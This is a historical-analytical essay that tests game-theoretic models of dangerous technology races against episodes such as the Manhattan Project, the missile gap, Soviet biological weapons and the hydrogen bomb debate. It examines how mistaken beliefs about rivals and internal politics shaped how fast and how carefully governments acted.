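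Race models differ on whether a worse shared catastrophe makes competitors more careful. In Polborn's model, the effect depends on how decisive the contest is. Each player chooses how powerful to make its technology. More power improves a player's chance of winning, but disaster follows if the most powerful version crosses an unknown limit. If the contest is decisive enough, everyone chooses maximum power, even if the prize is trivial compared with the catastrophe. In a less decisive contest, a larger catastrophe can support more restraint. With two players and a small prize, making the catastrophe ten times worse has about the same effect on whether restraint can last as making the contest one-tenth as decisive.

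The decision to go ahead with Trinity cannot settle the disagreement. If the physicists believed the risk was practically zero, the expected loss was also practically zero, however terrible the disaster would have been. Every model would then predict that they would go ahead.

Compton's statements suggest that the size of the risk mattered. If the bomb raised the chance of winning the war by 50 percentage points, and three in a million was the most risk he would accept in return, then avoiding defeat was worth about six millionths as much to him as avoiding the end of humanity. In Armstrong's model, his enmity towards Nazi Germany would be about 0.000006, whereas modellers often use values such as 0.5 or 0.9 in their examples. With enmity that low, even a tiny lead would be enough for the leader to choose complete safety. But Compton may have invented the three-in-a-million figure, and he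 never had to act on it.

The physicists' wartime behaviour is better evidence. In Tan's formula, the size of the catastrophe cancels out, so a risk of three in a million matters only because it makes the prize about three in a million less likely. That would hardly justify a detailed study, yet Teller had Konopinski do one even after Bethe had found ignition incredibly unlikely. The most natural explanation is that the possible loss was large enough to make even a very small probability worth studying.

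This supports the view that the prospect of a larger catastrophe encourages precautions, but only for precautions that take little time or effort. A few physicists did the work, and neither Bethe nor Ord mentions any delay to the bomb. Race models are mainly about precautions that could make a competitor lose its lead.

Giving up the bomb might not have removed the danger. As Ord points out, if Teller had been right, a secret German test could have ignited the atmosphere as easily as an American one. Tan's model assumes that a rival will deploy anyway, while Compton's remark about accepting Nazi rule assumes that the Germans would not run the same test. The physicists would have faced this problem only if Konopinski had found a substantial risk while they still feared that Germany was close to a bomb.

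## Secret archives and mistaken beliefs about rivals

Germany was never close to an atomic bomb, but the physicists at Los Alamos did not know that. Race models use what each competitor knows about the other's position to predict how both will behave. A historian who uses the true positions may therefore be testing a model on a situation that nobody at the time thought they were in.

### Three gaps in the evidence

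Armstrong's formula shows how much a mistaken belief about the lead can matter. Suppose the leader's real advantage is 0.4 and enmity is 0.5. A leader that knows this chooses a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. If it wrongly believes its advantage is only 0.1, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%.

Overestimating a rival endangers everyone in this model, but the main effect of underestimating one is that the leader can lose. If the leader's real advantage is 0.1 and both sides know it, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2. If it believes its advantage is 0.4, it chooses 0.8. A laggard that notices the mistake can then win with safety just under 0.7, so the chance of disaster is about 30% instead of 80%.

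These figures do not fit the model well. The teams in Armstrong's model and the states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' version may be uncertain about a rival's capability, but they know how likely each possible level is. Neither version allows for players who are confidently wrong about a rival, as several real governments were.

Historians also have to separate what officials knew at the time from what anyone can read now. Otherwise they may credit officials with facts that emerged later, or miss facts that officials had but that remain in closed files. The Gaither Report, officially the Security Resources Panel's *Deterrence & Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957), is a typical case. It warned President Eisenhower about Soviet missiles. The National Security Council refused to release it to The New York Times in October 1972, but a review committee reversed that decision in January 1973. The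 CIA's copy still had deletions in 2012. An annex to the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) became public only in July 2011.

Countries open their archives at very different rates, too. A historian can follow American estimates of Soviet missiles almost year by year, including the dissents of each military service, but Soviet estimates of American missiles are much harder to find. Testing a race model requires knowing what both sides believed, so a historian who has only one side's papers has to guess what the other side believed.

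### The German bomb

The Allies had good reasons to fear a German bomb. As Ord recounts, the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and by the end of April 1939 the German war office had a secret project. Like the Americans and British, the Soviet Union thought the Germans were the most likely to succeed, so its first atomic spying, in 1940, was on Germany.

In June 1942, Hitler decided against a full atomic bomb programme. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022), Speer and the German physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and other arms production needed the materials and workers. Ord dates the major American commitment to September 1942, when the project got its highest priority rating and General Groves took charge. The United States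 therefore began its all-out effort about three months after Hitler's decision.

The Allies could have tried harder to learn about the German project. Ord finds it puzzling that they spied on it so little, since fear of it was a main reason for their own project and they went to great lengths to sabotage plants that supplied it with heavy water. American teams raced ahead of the troops in France and Germany to look for evidence, but only after the Normandy landings of June 1944. In November 1944, one of these teams, the Alsos mission, found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one. That autumn, the physicist Joseph Rotblat heard from a British colleague that there was no German programme to deter, and he left Los Alamos, but the American project continued.

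The United States therefore kept racing for more than two years after Germany had dropped out. If a historian uses the real positions, the United States has a huge lead and Armstrong's model predicts complete safety. If the historian uses the positions the Americans believed, their lead is small or even negative, and the model predicts that they would take risks. Only the second prediction is a fair test of the model, and it requires evidence of how close the project's leaders thought Germany was at each date.

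### The missile gap

The missile gap was the belief, common in the United States between 1957 and 1961, that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first ICBM, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. On 7 November, a panel under H. Rowan Gaither submitted its report, *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957), to the National Security Council. The report warned that by 1959 American bombers might be "almost completely vulnerable" to Soviet missiles. Five days later, the intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if it hurried. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961.

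The figure of 500 came from an earlier scare about bombers, according to a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. In 1956, the agencies had predicted 500 Soviet long-range bombers. Air Force analysts had assumed that a Moscow factory built them in batches of ten. CIA economists then studied photographs of the planes' tail numbers and found numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was building batches of five, so the forecast was about double what it should have been. By Kaplan's account, the Air Force then essentially replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number.

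Analysts could interpret the same evidence in opposite ways. By August 1958, the CIA had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made the American Atlas missile, pointed out that his firm needed at least 20 tests before a missile was ready. He accepted the forecast of 500 Soviet missiles, so he concluded that the CIA must be missing tests. The CIA instead trusted its count, came to doubt the forecast, and slowly concluded that the Soviet Union must be building few missiles.

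New evidence arrived from August 1960, when the first successful Corona spy satellite photographed more of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights of the U-2 spy plane had. In spring 1961, the Soviet colonel Oleg Penkovsky told the CIA and the British that Premier Nikita Khrushchev's boasts about missiles were a bluff. Forecasts for mid-1963 then fell quickly:

| Date of estimate | CIA or joint estimate of Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963 | Air Force | Army and Navy |
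|---|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 400 | 700 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 |
| September 1961 | 75–125 | About 250 | Joined the joint estimate |

The last joint forecast was good. The CIA's *National Intelligence Estimate* for late 1963 put the number of working launchers on 1 October at 105 to 120.

Popular accounts often claim that the Americans discovered in 1961 that the Soviet Union had just four ICBMs. The figure comes from Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on the problem at RAND, a research institute funded mainly by the Air Force. His memoir, quoted in the Bulletin's article, says the 1961 estimate found "exactly four ICBMs" against about 40 American ones. The released text of the CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), dated 21 September, gives 10 to 25 launchers. It adds that the true force might be only "a few launchers", while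 the Air Force dissented and put it at about 50. The June estimate was 50 to 100. Ellsberg's four may be closer to the truth than the official range, but it was not the official conclusion. Against 40 American missiles, 10 to 25 Soviet launchers would mean an American advantage of between 1.6 to 1 and 4 to 1, rather than the 10 to 1 implied by Ellsberg's figure.

Analysts had several reasons to overestimate Soviet missile strength. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) blames mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival will act as one's own country would. Analysts who had no data on Soviet factories used American ones as a guide. In February 1959, Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union was mass-producing ICBMs. The US Air Force also had an interest in high estimates because they justified more bombers and missiles of its own.

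The Army and Navy made the lowest forecasts, but few colleagues took them seriously. Both services competed with the Air Force for money, and the head of naval intelligence, Keith Brewer, had refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Someone inclined to play down every Soviet achievement was bound to be right when others exaggerated, so the Navy's success in 1961 is weak evidence that it had reasoned well.

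The United States also had no single belief about Soviet missile numbers that a modeller could use. After 1958, RAND no longer received the national estimates and relied on the Air Force's figures. Its analysts thought they were being cautious when they tested their conclusions against 150 or 250 Soviet missiles. They did not know that some agencies expected only 50. Eisenhower had asked an aide to find out what had happened to the Soviet bombers predicted earlier, and the answer left him sceptical of the supposed missile gap.

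### Rivals who were closer than they seemed

American intelligence made the opposite mistake about the first Soviet atomic bomb. In July 1948, it gave mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest possible one. The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949.

The Americans had misjudged how much help the Soviet Union was getting. Ord cites a Soviet estimate that spies supplied about 10,000 typewritten pages, and historians often estimate that this material saved the Soviets one to two years. Uranium captured in Germany brought the first Soviet plutonium reactor forward by about another year, although the Americans and British had tried to corner the world's supply.

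American secrecy gave the Soviet Union clues. In 1940, Soviet scientists inferred that an American bomb project existed because well-known physicists had stopped publishing. On 12 August 1945, the United States released an official account of the project. The second edition left out a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission shut down the reaction. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line, noticed the omission and realised that the problem was important. The Soviet Union, the laggard, therefore knew a good deal about the American project, while the United States knew little about the Soviet one. Both Armstrong and Emery-Xu and colleagues solve their models only for cases in which the two sides have the same kind of information, so their results do not cover this combination.

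The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for much longer. President Nixon renounced such weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. In 1972 the two countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet government then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside a nominally civilian drug and vaccine organisation.

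In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American officials suspected the truth, but Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

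Western governments underestimated the Soviet programme in this episode. Soviet officials apparently thought that the United States was ahead in genetics and would cheat on the convention, so they overestimated an American programme that no longer existed. Whether the case counts as an overestimate or an underestimate therefore depends on whose beliefs one examines.

### Whether racers usually overestimate their rivals

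Haydn Belfield, who studies catastrophic risks, regards the German bomb and the missile gap as two examples of the same mistake. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Belfield and Christian Ruhl argue that some of the best scientists and strategists of their time wrongly believed they were racing a totalitarian enemy, so they hurried to build weapons that might otherwise have come later. Several called this the greatest mistake of their lives. Belfield and Ruhl blame biases that make people see threats where there are none, and note that officials sidelined dissenters and kept the true missile figures secret. They want policymakers to be sceptical of claims about an "AI gap" with China.

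They argue that a mistaken belief in a race can start a real one. Without the American project, they write, the Soviet Union could not have stolen its secrets and built a bomb so quickly. Most race models treat the list of competitors as fixed before the race begins, but in this case America's mistaken fear of Germany helped make the Soviet Union a competitor.

Commenters objected that Belfield had picked cases that fit his argument. The American failure to foresee the 1949 test is one counterexample. Belfield agreed that two cases cannot establish a general tendency, and said he meant them as a cautionary tale.

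Another objection was that racing was reasonable given what people knew. Suppose that facing a German bomb without one's own would have been 20 times as bad as building a bomb needlessly. It would then make sense to start a project whenever the chance of a German bomb was above 5%. A government that faced ten such threats, each with a 10% chance of being real, would be right to start ten projects, even though on average nine would turn out to be needless. So needless races aren't evidence that anyone overestimated a rival. If racing also risks a catastrophe for everyone, a needless project adds to that danger and the threshold should be higher, but it could still be reasonable to start projects that turn out to be needless.

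Belfield accepts that the scientists were right to press for a bomb in 1942, given what they could have known. His stronger criticisms are that better intelligence would have been valuable and that neither arms programme stopped once the truth was known.

Testing whether people overestimate rivals requires comparing a full set of forecasts with what happened. *Rivals, but No "Race"* (Wohlstetter, 1974) does this for 51 predictions of Soviet missile and bomber forces that two American defence secretaries made to Congress, mostly after the missile gap. The eventual Soviet force exceeded the middle of the predicted range in 49 cases and the top in 42. On average, the Soviet Union added at least twice as many missiles as predicted.

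These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. The same officials made the 51 predictions year after year with similar methods, so the errors are closer to a handful of independent mistakes. Albert Wohlstetter also had a reputation to defend, because his RAND studies of bomber vulnerability had relied on the high estimates of the 1950s. An article in The New York Review of Books replied that Soviet strength had rarely exceeded the government's "worst case" and that experts had usually overestimated it. But the article discusses the intelligence agencies' estimates, while Wohlstetter counted secretaries' statements to Congress, so both could be right.

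The direction of the error also seems to have changed over time. Pavel Podvig reports in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) that by the mid-1970s, some projections gave the Soviet Union as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. In a summary on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2008), he concludes that the United States had seriously overestimated the Soviet missile force. American forecasts put the first Soviet bomb too late, and they put missile numbers too high in the late 1950s, too low in the 1960s and too high again in the 1970s. Analysts may have overcorrected after each embarrassing mistake. This record gives little support to the idea of a constant bias in either direction.

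Wohlstetter also challenged the assumption that governments overreact when they overestimate a rival. In the 1950s, the United States spent heavily on defences against bombers partly because its planners assumed they would not face ICBMs before the late 1960s. This underestimate led to more spending. Later, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara cited the expected growth of Soviet missile forces as a reason not to build a full missile defence for American cities. Historians therefore have to document both what a government believed and how that belief changed its decisions.

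### Testing the predictions about information

Armstrong's model generally predicts that knowing rivals' capabilities makes a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues predict that it makes a race less dangerous, unless the race is highly decisive. To choose between these predictions, a historian needs an episode in which competitors learned more about each other's capabilities, and a record of how careful they were before and after.

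The missile gap comes closest. In September 1961, American officials learned that the United States was well ahead. A month later, they used a speech by Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric to show the Soviet Union that they knew this. Under either model, the side that is ahead should become more careful when it discovers that its lead is so large.

One measure of care is the use of airborne alert, which kept armed bombers in the air so that missiles could not destroy them on the ground, but made nuclear accidents more likely. The B-52 that broke up over Goldsboro in January 1961 was on such a flight, eight months before the estimate that undercut belief in the missile gap. A mistaken belief about a rival may therefore have contributed to one of the best-known near misses. But airborne alert flights continued until 1968, and the United States kept building ICBMs, so the new estimate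 seems to have changed little.

This counts against the models only if fear of Soviet missiles was the real reason for the flights. Kaplan describes other motives. Pilots liked to fly, and constant flying wore out the bombers, so the Air Force could expect new ones sooner. The lead also looked temporary, since analysts expected the Soviet force to grow several times over by mid-1963. A leader that expects its rival to catch up has less reason to relax than one in Armstrong's model, where capabilities never change.

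The Soviet reaction does not fit a simple version of either prediction. In 1962, Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, within range of the United States. Historians disagree about how much he did so to make up for the Soviet shortage of ICBMs and how much to protect Cuba. If the shortage mattered, the Soviet Union took a great gamble shortly after the United States had exposed Soviet weakness. By contrast, Emery-Xu and colleagues expect competitors who learn that they are far apart to compete less. But the gamble is at most indirect evidence, because it involved placing existing weapons, not cutting safety to finish an invention.

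The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, showed American officials that their lead was smaller than they had believed. Five months later, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. This fits the prediction that a leader takes more risks when a rival gets close, if hurrying counts as taking a risk. A proper check of this prediction would compare safety rules at American laboratories and test sites before and after August 1949.

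The German episode cannot show which of the two predictions is right. The Allies were poorly informed for most of the war, and once they learned the truth, they no longer believed they had a rival. But both models describe competitors who remain in the race.

Fudenberg and Koh's prediction fits the history better. In their model, restraint is harder to maintain when each side is slow to discover what the other is doing. The Soviet Union cheated on the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention for almost two decades. Detection was slow because the convention had no inspections and a laboratory is easy to disguise. The Soviet Union largely kept to another agreement it signed that year with the United States, which limited missile launchers. Satellites could count the launchers, so detection was fast.

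But the two agreements differed in other ways. The missile agreement left each side with a huge arsenal, so complying was a smaller sacrifice than giving up a whole class of weapons. The United States kept its side of the biological convention although it could not inspect Soviet laboratories. American officials thought that biological weapons added little for a country with nuclear ones. If so, they had no reason to race, whatever the Soviet Union did, and no reason to cheat, even if cheating would be detected slowly.

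### Programmes that never enter the sample

Historians are more likely to learn that a government exaggerated a rival's threat than that it overlooked a secret programme. Exaggeration leaves a record of budgets, speeches and alarmed reports, and the error eventually becomes clear when the expected weapons are not found. A government that overlooks a programme writes nothing about it, so historians can discover the mistake only if the programme is later revealed.

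Suppose governments overestimated rivals 20 times and overlooked a rival's programme 20 times. If historians discover 90% of the overestimates and 30% of the overlooked programmes, their sample will contain 18 overestimates and 6 overlooked programmes. They would conclude that three-quarters of such mistakes are overestimates, although the real share is half. Missing files therefore bias the record in favour of Belfield's view, and collecting more cases in the same way would not remove the bias.

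Some programmes are much easier to hide than others. If a rival has k sites and an observer would find each with probability d, the chance of missing them all is (1 − d)ᵏ. In September 1961, American analysts thought they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where the Soviet Union was most likely to put ICBMs. A force of about 100 launchers, in complexes of eight, would need about 12 sites. With a 50% chance of finding each site, the chance of missing all 12 was about 1 in 4,000. Suppose instead that a country has ten biological laboratories that look like vaccine factories, and an observer has a 5% chance of recognising each. The chance of missing all ten is 60%. The absence of evidence was therefore much stronger evidence against a large missile force than it would be against a biological programme.

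The calculation assumes that sites are as likely to be in the photographed areas as elsewhere and that they look like missile sites. George Keegan, an intelligence officer at Strategic Air Command, rejected both assumptions and claimed that the Soviet Union was hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries. Photographs of empty fields could not refute this claim. Keegan was wrong about missiles, but a similar claim in 1980 that the Soviet Union was hiding weapons work in vaccine factories would have been right.

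The programmes that historians know best are also an unusual group. Germany lost a war and the Soviet Union collapsed, which gave outsiders access to papers and scientists that the governments had meant to keep secret. A country that ran a secret programme, closed it quietly and survived would be missing from the known cases. Those cases exaggerate how reckless competitors are if the missing countries were more careful, but make racing look safer than it was if the missing countries were just better at hiding accidents.

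### What a newly opened archive could settle

Russia has never opened its main military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors, and many of their records remain secret. If it ever releases those records, readers will probably find something to support whatever they already believe. Researchers could guard against this by writing down beforehand what each explanation of the Soviet decision implies.

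| Explanation | What files from 1969–1975 should contain | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of American cheating | Intelligence reports of a hidden American programme that reached leaders before they decided | Reports that the Americans had really stopped, with no effect on Soviet plans |
| Confidence of not being caught | Discussion of how long detection would take; opposition to inspections for that reason | Leaders who expected early exposure and went ahead anyway |
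| Pressure from institutes and ministries | Expansion plans older than the convention; disputes over budgets and posts | Institutes that opposed or did not expect the expansion |

A director's request for money that mentioned an American threat would do little to distinguish the third explanation, pressure from institutes, from the first, because it would be about as likely under either. Reports that the Americans had stopped, followed by no change in Soviet plans, would distinguish them much better. If a researcher put the chance of finding this combination at 60% under the third explanation and 10% under the first, finding it would favour the third by 6 to 1.

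If the same files included safety records, they could test the main claim of Armstrong's race model, which predicts that laboratories would take fewer precautions when officials thought the Americans were close. Fudenberg and Koh's model is about whether restraint lasts. Before the archive opened, researchers would have to choose a measure of precaution, such as spending on air filters or the number of reported infections, and the dates on which Soviet beliefs about the United States changed. They would also have to decide how to treat a partial release. A government that chooses which files to publish may leave out the accidents, so a clean safety record in those files should be treated as weak evidence.

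American papers allow a much smaller test. The released text of the September 1961 missile estimate still has dozens of blank lines, some of them in the passages on Soviet launch sites. One of those passages may contain a count of four missiles at Plesetsk if Ellsberg remembered correctly, but none will if he was really recalling the low end of the range.

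## Records of how governments and laboratories decided

Intelligence estimates can show what officials believed about a rival, but not how a government turned those beliefs into a decision. Most race models leave out this step by treating each side as a unitary actor, meaning that a state or firm chooses as one person with one set of aims would. Real governments decide through committees, budgets and quarrels, and the people involved leave minutes, letters and diaries. These records can show whether the simplification makes the models' predictions wrong or only leaves out detail.

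### Allison's three models

The best-known alternative to the unitary actor comes from *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968), which gives three kinds of explanation for why the United States responded to Soviet missiles in Cuba with a naval blockade in October 1962. Allison expanded the paper into a book, *Essence of Decision* (1971).

In Model I, the unitary actor model, the analyst assumes that the nation chose the best means to some goal, and works backwards from the action to the goal. President Kennedy's advisers considered six main courses, from doing nothing to invading Cuba. An air strike looked attractive until the Air Force said it could not guarantee that it would destroy every missile. A blockade was firmer than diplomacy and less dangerous than an attack, and it left the next move to Khrushchev in waters the US Navy dominated.

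Model II treats government action as the output of large organisations that follow standard procedures. Allison thought that leaders could disturb these organisations but had little control over them, so an organisation's past behaviour is the best guide to what it will do. For example, Soviet crews built the Cuban missile sites in their usual pattern, perhaps only because they always built them that way.

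In Model III, government action results from bargaining among officials who have different goals and different amounts of power. The outcome may be one that none of them intended.

Allison compares the three models to ways of explaining a game of chess. Someone who saw only the moves would assume that one player was trying to win. But each set of pieces might be moving by its own routine, or several players might be bargaining over the moves. With bargaining, black might lose a knight without any gain in return because the loss made the black rook more important.

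A laboratory may likewise have skipped a safety trial because its director feared a rival (Model I), because its standard schedule never included such a trial (Model II), or because the head of testing lost an argument with the head of production (Model III). Race models include only the first explanation.

### The case against Allison's versions

Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, admired Allison's book but found its models too loosely specified to test. They sorted models of policymaking by four assumptions: how many people decide, whether they share goals, how rational they are and how much they know. Allison's Models II and III could belong in the same category, in which many imperfectly rational officials pursue conflicting goals. A document that seems to support one model may therefore support the other equally well.

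Model III also includes so many influences, down to officials' personalities and metabolisms, that it rules out almost nothing. One of its few definite propositions is "where you stand depends on where you sit", which means that officials argue for their departments' interests. In the missile crisis, the secretary of defense at first took a fairly dovish position, although many of his uniformed subordinates were hawks. It is unclear whether this counts against Model III, since Allison allows for many other influences.

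Bendor and Hammond think the inference in Model II from simple routines to predictable behaviour is wrong. Suppose an agency sets each year's decision to 3.7x(1 − x), where x is last year's decision. Starting from 0.4, the next four decisions are 0.888, 0.368, 0.861 and 0.444, and the sequence never settles down.

Organisations can also be more reliable than their parts. If n independent teams each have a chance p of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In December 1942, the Manhattan Project decided to build plants for three ways of making bomb material because its leaders expected at least one to fail. If each had an independent 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would have been 87.5%.

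Bendor and Hammond's criticism of Model I matters most for race models. Allison's rational nation has one main goal, chooses once, faces no uncertainty and does not consider how its rival will respond. Bendor and Hammond argue that such a weak version was almost bound to compare badly with the other two models. Race models already include rivals who respond to each other, and many include uncertainty, so the failure of Allison's Model I is not evidence against them.

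Bendor and Hammond also ask why a president would bargain with people he can dismiss. They answer that it is mainly because subordinates may have allies outside the executive branch, especially in Congress, or may know things that he doesn't. Even then, officials who share a goal and disagree only about how to reach it have reason to persuade each other rather than bargain. In the missile crisis, Kennedy got the option that he and his closest associates preferred, which Model III would not lead us to expect.

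These criticisms suggest narrower versions of Allison's models that historical records could contradict. The table applies them to two American decisions.

| | Manhattan Project after Germany drops out | Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Unitary race model | Effort falls or safety rises | The United States speeds up because the Soviet Union is closer than it thought |
| Routine | Work follows the existing schedule | Laboratories extend the bomb work they already do |
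| Bargaining | Officials who would suffer from stopping keep the project going | The camp with the strongest outside allies gets what it most needs, and officials postpone the rest |
| Records that could separate them | Budgets; the pace of work after Japan's surrender; any discussion of stopping | Private reasons for the order; what it left undecided; whether later changes followed news about the rival |

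### The Manhattan Project without a German rival

By the end of 1944, American intelligence had established that Germany was not close to a bomb. In the *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945), dated 23 April, Groves reported that there no longer seemed any possibility of Germany using one in the war, and he saw no prospect of a Japanese bomb. Yet American work on the bomb continued, and the Trinity test took place on 16 July, ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

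Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that the Los Alamos laboratory never worked harder at speeding up than between Germany's surrender and the use of the bomb. If beating Germany to the bomb was the only purpose, this contradicts the race models, because a competitor whose only rival has dropped out can take every precaution without risking defeat.

There is little sign that safety improved either. In 1945, urine tests at Los Alamos suggested that some workers who purified plutonium were near or above the exposure limit. According to In Time and Place's *Plutonium Production*, the Hanford plant in Washington State released radioactive iodine straight into the air until it added filters in 1948. But these dangers were local, and race models are about dangers that rivals share.

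The war with Japan is the simplest explanation for the haste to build the bomb in 1945. In most race models, a competitor without rivals loses nothing by taking its time, but people were dying every week that the war continued. A unitary actor that wanted to end the war would have hurried even if nobody else was trying to build a bomb.

Groves wrote in his April memorandum that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". He had good reason to say so by then, but there is earlier evidence. Makhijani's 1995 article *"Always" the Target?* describes the minutes of the project's Military Policy Committee meeting on 5 May 1943. Its members generally favoured dropping the first bomb on the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific. They preferred a Japanese target because the Germans would be more likely to learn from a bomb that failed to explode. In 1943, then, the fear of a German bomb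 coexisted with a plan to use the American one on Japan.

Groves's budget also fits this explanation. His figures imply that construction spending would fall from about $106 million a month in April–June 1945 to $16 million a month over the following year, as the plants neared completion, while operating spending would rise from about $47 million a month to $58 million. He expected "appreciable savings" if the war ended before June 1946, so he linked the project's costs to the defeat of Japan, not Germany.

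The slowdown after Japan surrendered is even better evidence that momentum alone did not keep the bomb project going. In April 1945, Groves hoped to have an implosion bomb ready every ten days from late August. At that pace, the United States would have made about 30 by the middle of 1946. It had about nine, because many scientists had gone home and the plants had problems.

The Soviet Union was the obvious next rival. Groves told Stimson that the Soviet government had been trying to get information about the project since early 1943, and that the United States must keep its lead. But he also thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb. A race model predicts that a leader who believes it is that far ahead will be cautious.

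The Soviet Union seems to have affected the timing of the Trinity test more than the decision to continue. President Truman was due to meet Stalin at Potsdam from 17 July, and Oppenheimer recalled great pressure to test the bomb before then. The meeting was a reason to avoid delay even though the Soviet Union was far from having a bomb.

### Sunk cost, blame and momentum

Another explanation is that officials continued because they had already spent so much. By the end of March 1945, the project had cost $1,493 million, and Groves expected to spend another $457 million by the end of June. That was about three-quarters of what the United States would spend by the eve of the first test. Someone who ignored past spending could still have thought the bomb worth the remaining quarter.

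Officials also had personal reasons to finish the Manhattan Project. Jack Madigan of the War Department joked that if the project succeeded, Congress would not investigate it, and that if it failed, Congress would not investigate anything else. In March 1945, James Byrnes, who ran the Office of War Mobilization, warned President Roosevelt that failure would bring "relentless investigation and criticism". Harry Truman, then a senator, had wanted to investigate the project in 1944.

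Suppose finishing the bomb is worth B to the country and will cost a further C. A unitary actor continues if B is greater than C. An official who would suffer a personal loss F from being blamed for stopping continues if B + F is greater than C. Fear of blame therefore changes the decision only if C lies between B and B + F. In 1945, C was fairly small and the people in charge thought B was very large, so fear of blame probably made no difference to whether they finished.

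The need to justify spending two billion dollars may have affected how officials used the bomb. An official with that need might not have welcomed a Japanese surrender before the bomb was ready, as one who only wanted the war to end would have. Makhijani cites a biography according to which Byrnes wanted to use the bomb quickly to "show results". Ord describes a strict timetable based on finishing the bombs before the war ended. Germany's defeat brought that deadline closer, which gave anyone who cared about it more reason to hurry, whereas a race model predicts less hurry when a rival drops out.

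Makhijani concludes that the atomic bomb project had become "unstoppable". Several facts fit this view. In *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, Stimson (1947) lists the three topics of his last talk with Roosevelt about the bomb: lingering doubts that it would work, its effects after the war, and what to tell the public. Whether to stop the project was not among them. A U.S. Army history reports that no responsible official ever questioned that the country would use such a bomb if it had one. The Target Committee (1945) met in Oppenheimer's office on 10 May, two days after the war in Europe ended. *Four Days in May* points out that Truman never signed an order to use the bomb.

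But officials who thought the answer was obvious would also have had no reason to discuss stopping. If the lack of discussion is about equally likely under both explanations, it does not help us choose between them. The fall in production after August 1945 does help, and it supports the explanation that the government was trying to win a war.

### Rotblat's departure

One scientist, Rotblat, did behave as a race model predicts. He left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, once he knew there was no German bomb to deter. In *Rotblat Account*, he also recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets.

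Rotblat asked other scientists why they stayed. Most often they said they were curious to see whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists were not troubled by the question at all. A unitary model can include the lives saved, but curiosity and career fears are private motives that could keep a laboratory running after its government had lost its reason to race.

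Rotblat published this account in 1985, four decades after the events. Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, reports biographer Andrew Brown's argument that the project partly pushed Rotblat out. Rotblat had kept his Polish citizenship, and a dispute over French scientists had given the British a reason to remove non-British members from their team. Wellerstein finds the story of Groves's remark plausible but a little "too perfect". In a comment on the article, the historian Stan Norris points out that Rotblat stayed for about eight months after hearing the remark. The news about Germany therefore explains his departure better than the remark does.

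Many of the other scientists may have continued without knowing the news about Germany. According to Norris, Groves tried to limit its spread to keep them working. The security chief at Los Alamos also told Rotblat not to discuss his reasons for leaving.

This secrecy is the best evidence that internal politics mattered. Race models assume that decision-makers know what their side knows. Groves controlled who learned that the rival had gone, so the news could affect the effort of only those who were told. Hans Bethe told Makhijani he was amazed to learn of the 1943 discussion about Truk, because he had thought Germany was the first target until it surrendered. Makhijani asks how many scientists would have left if they had known. One departure did not slow Los Alamos, which employed about 6,100 people, but losing a dozen leading physicists might have.

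### The hydrogen bomb debate

The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, led to a dispute in Washington over how to respond. Nobody yet knew how to build a hydrogen bomb, which scientists then called the "Super", but Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), urged the other commissioners to pursue one.

The AEC asked its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to start a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. At the end of October, all eight members present advised against it, although they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, wanted the United States never to build it. They argued that its destructive power had no natural limit, that fallout from a few such bombs might affect the whole world, and that atomic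 bombs would be enough to answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb.

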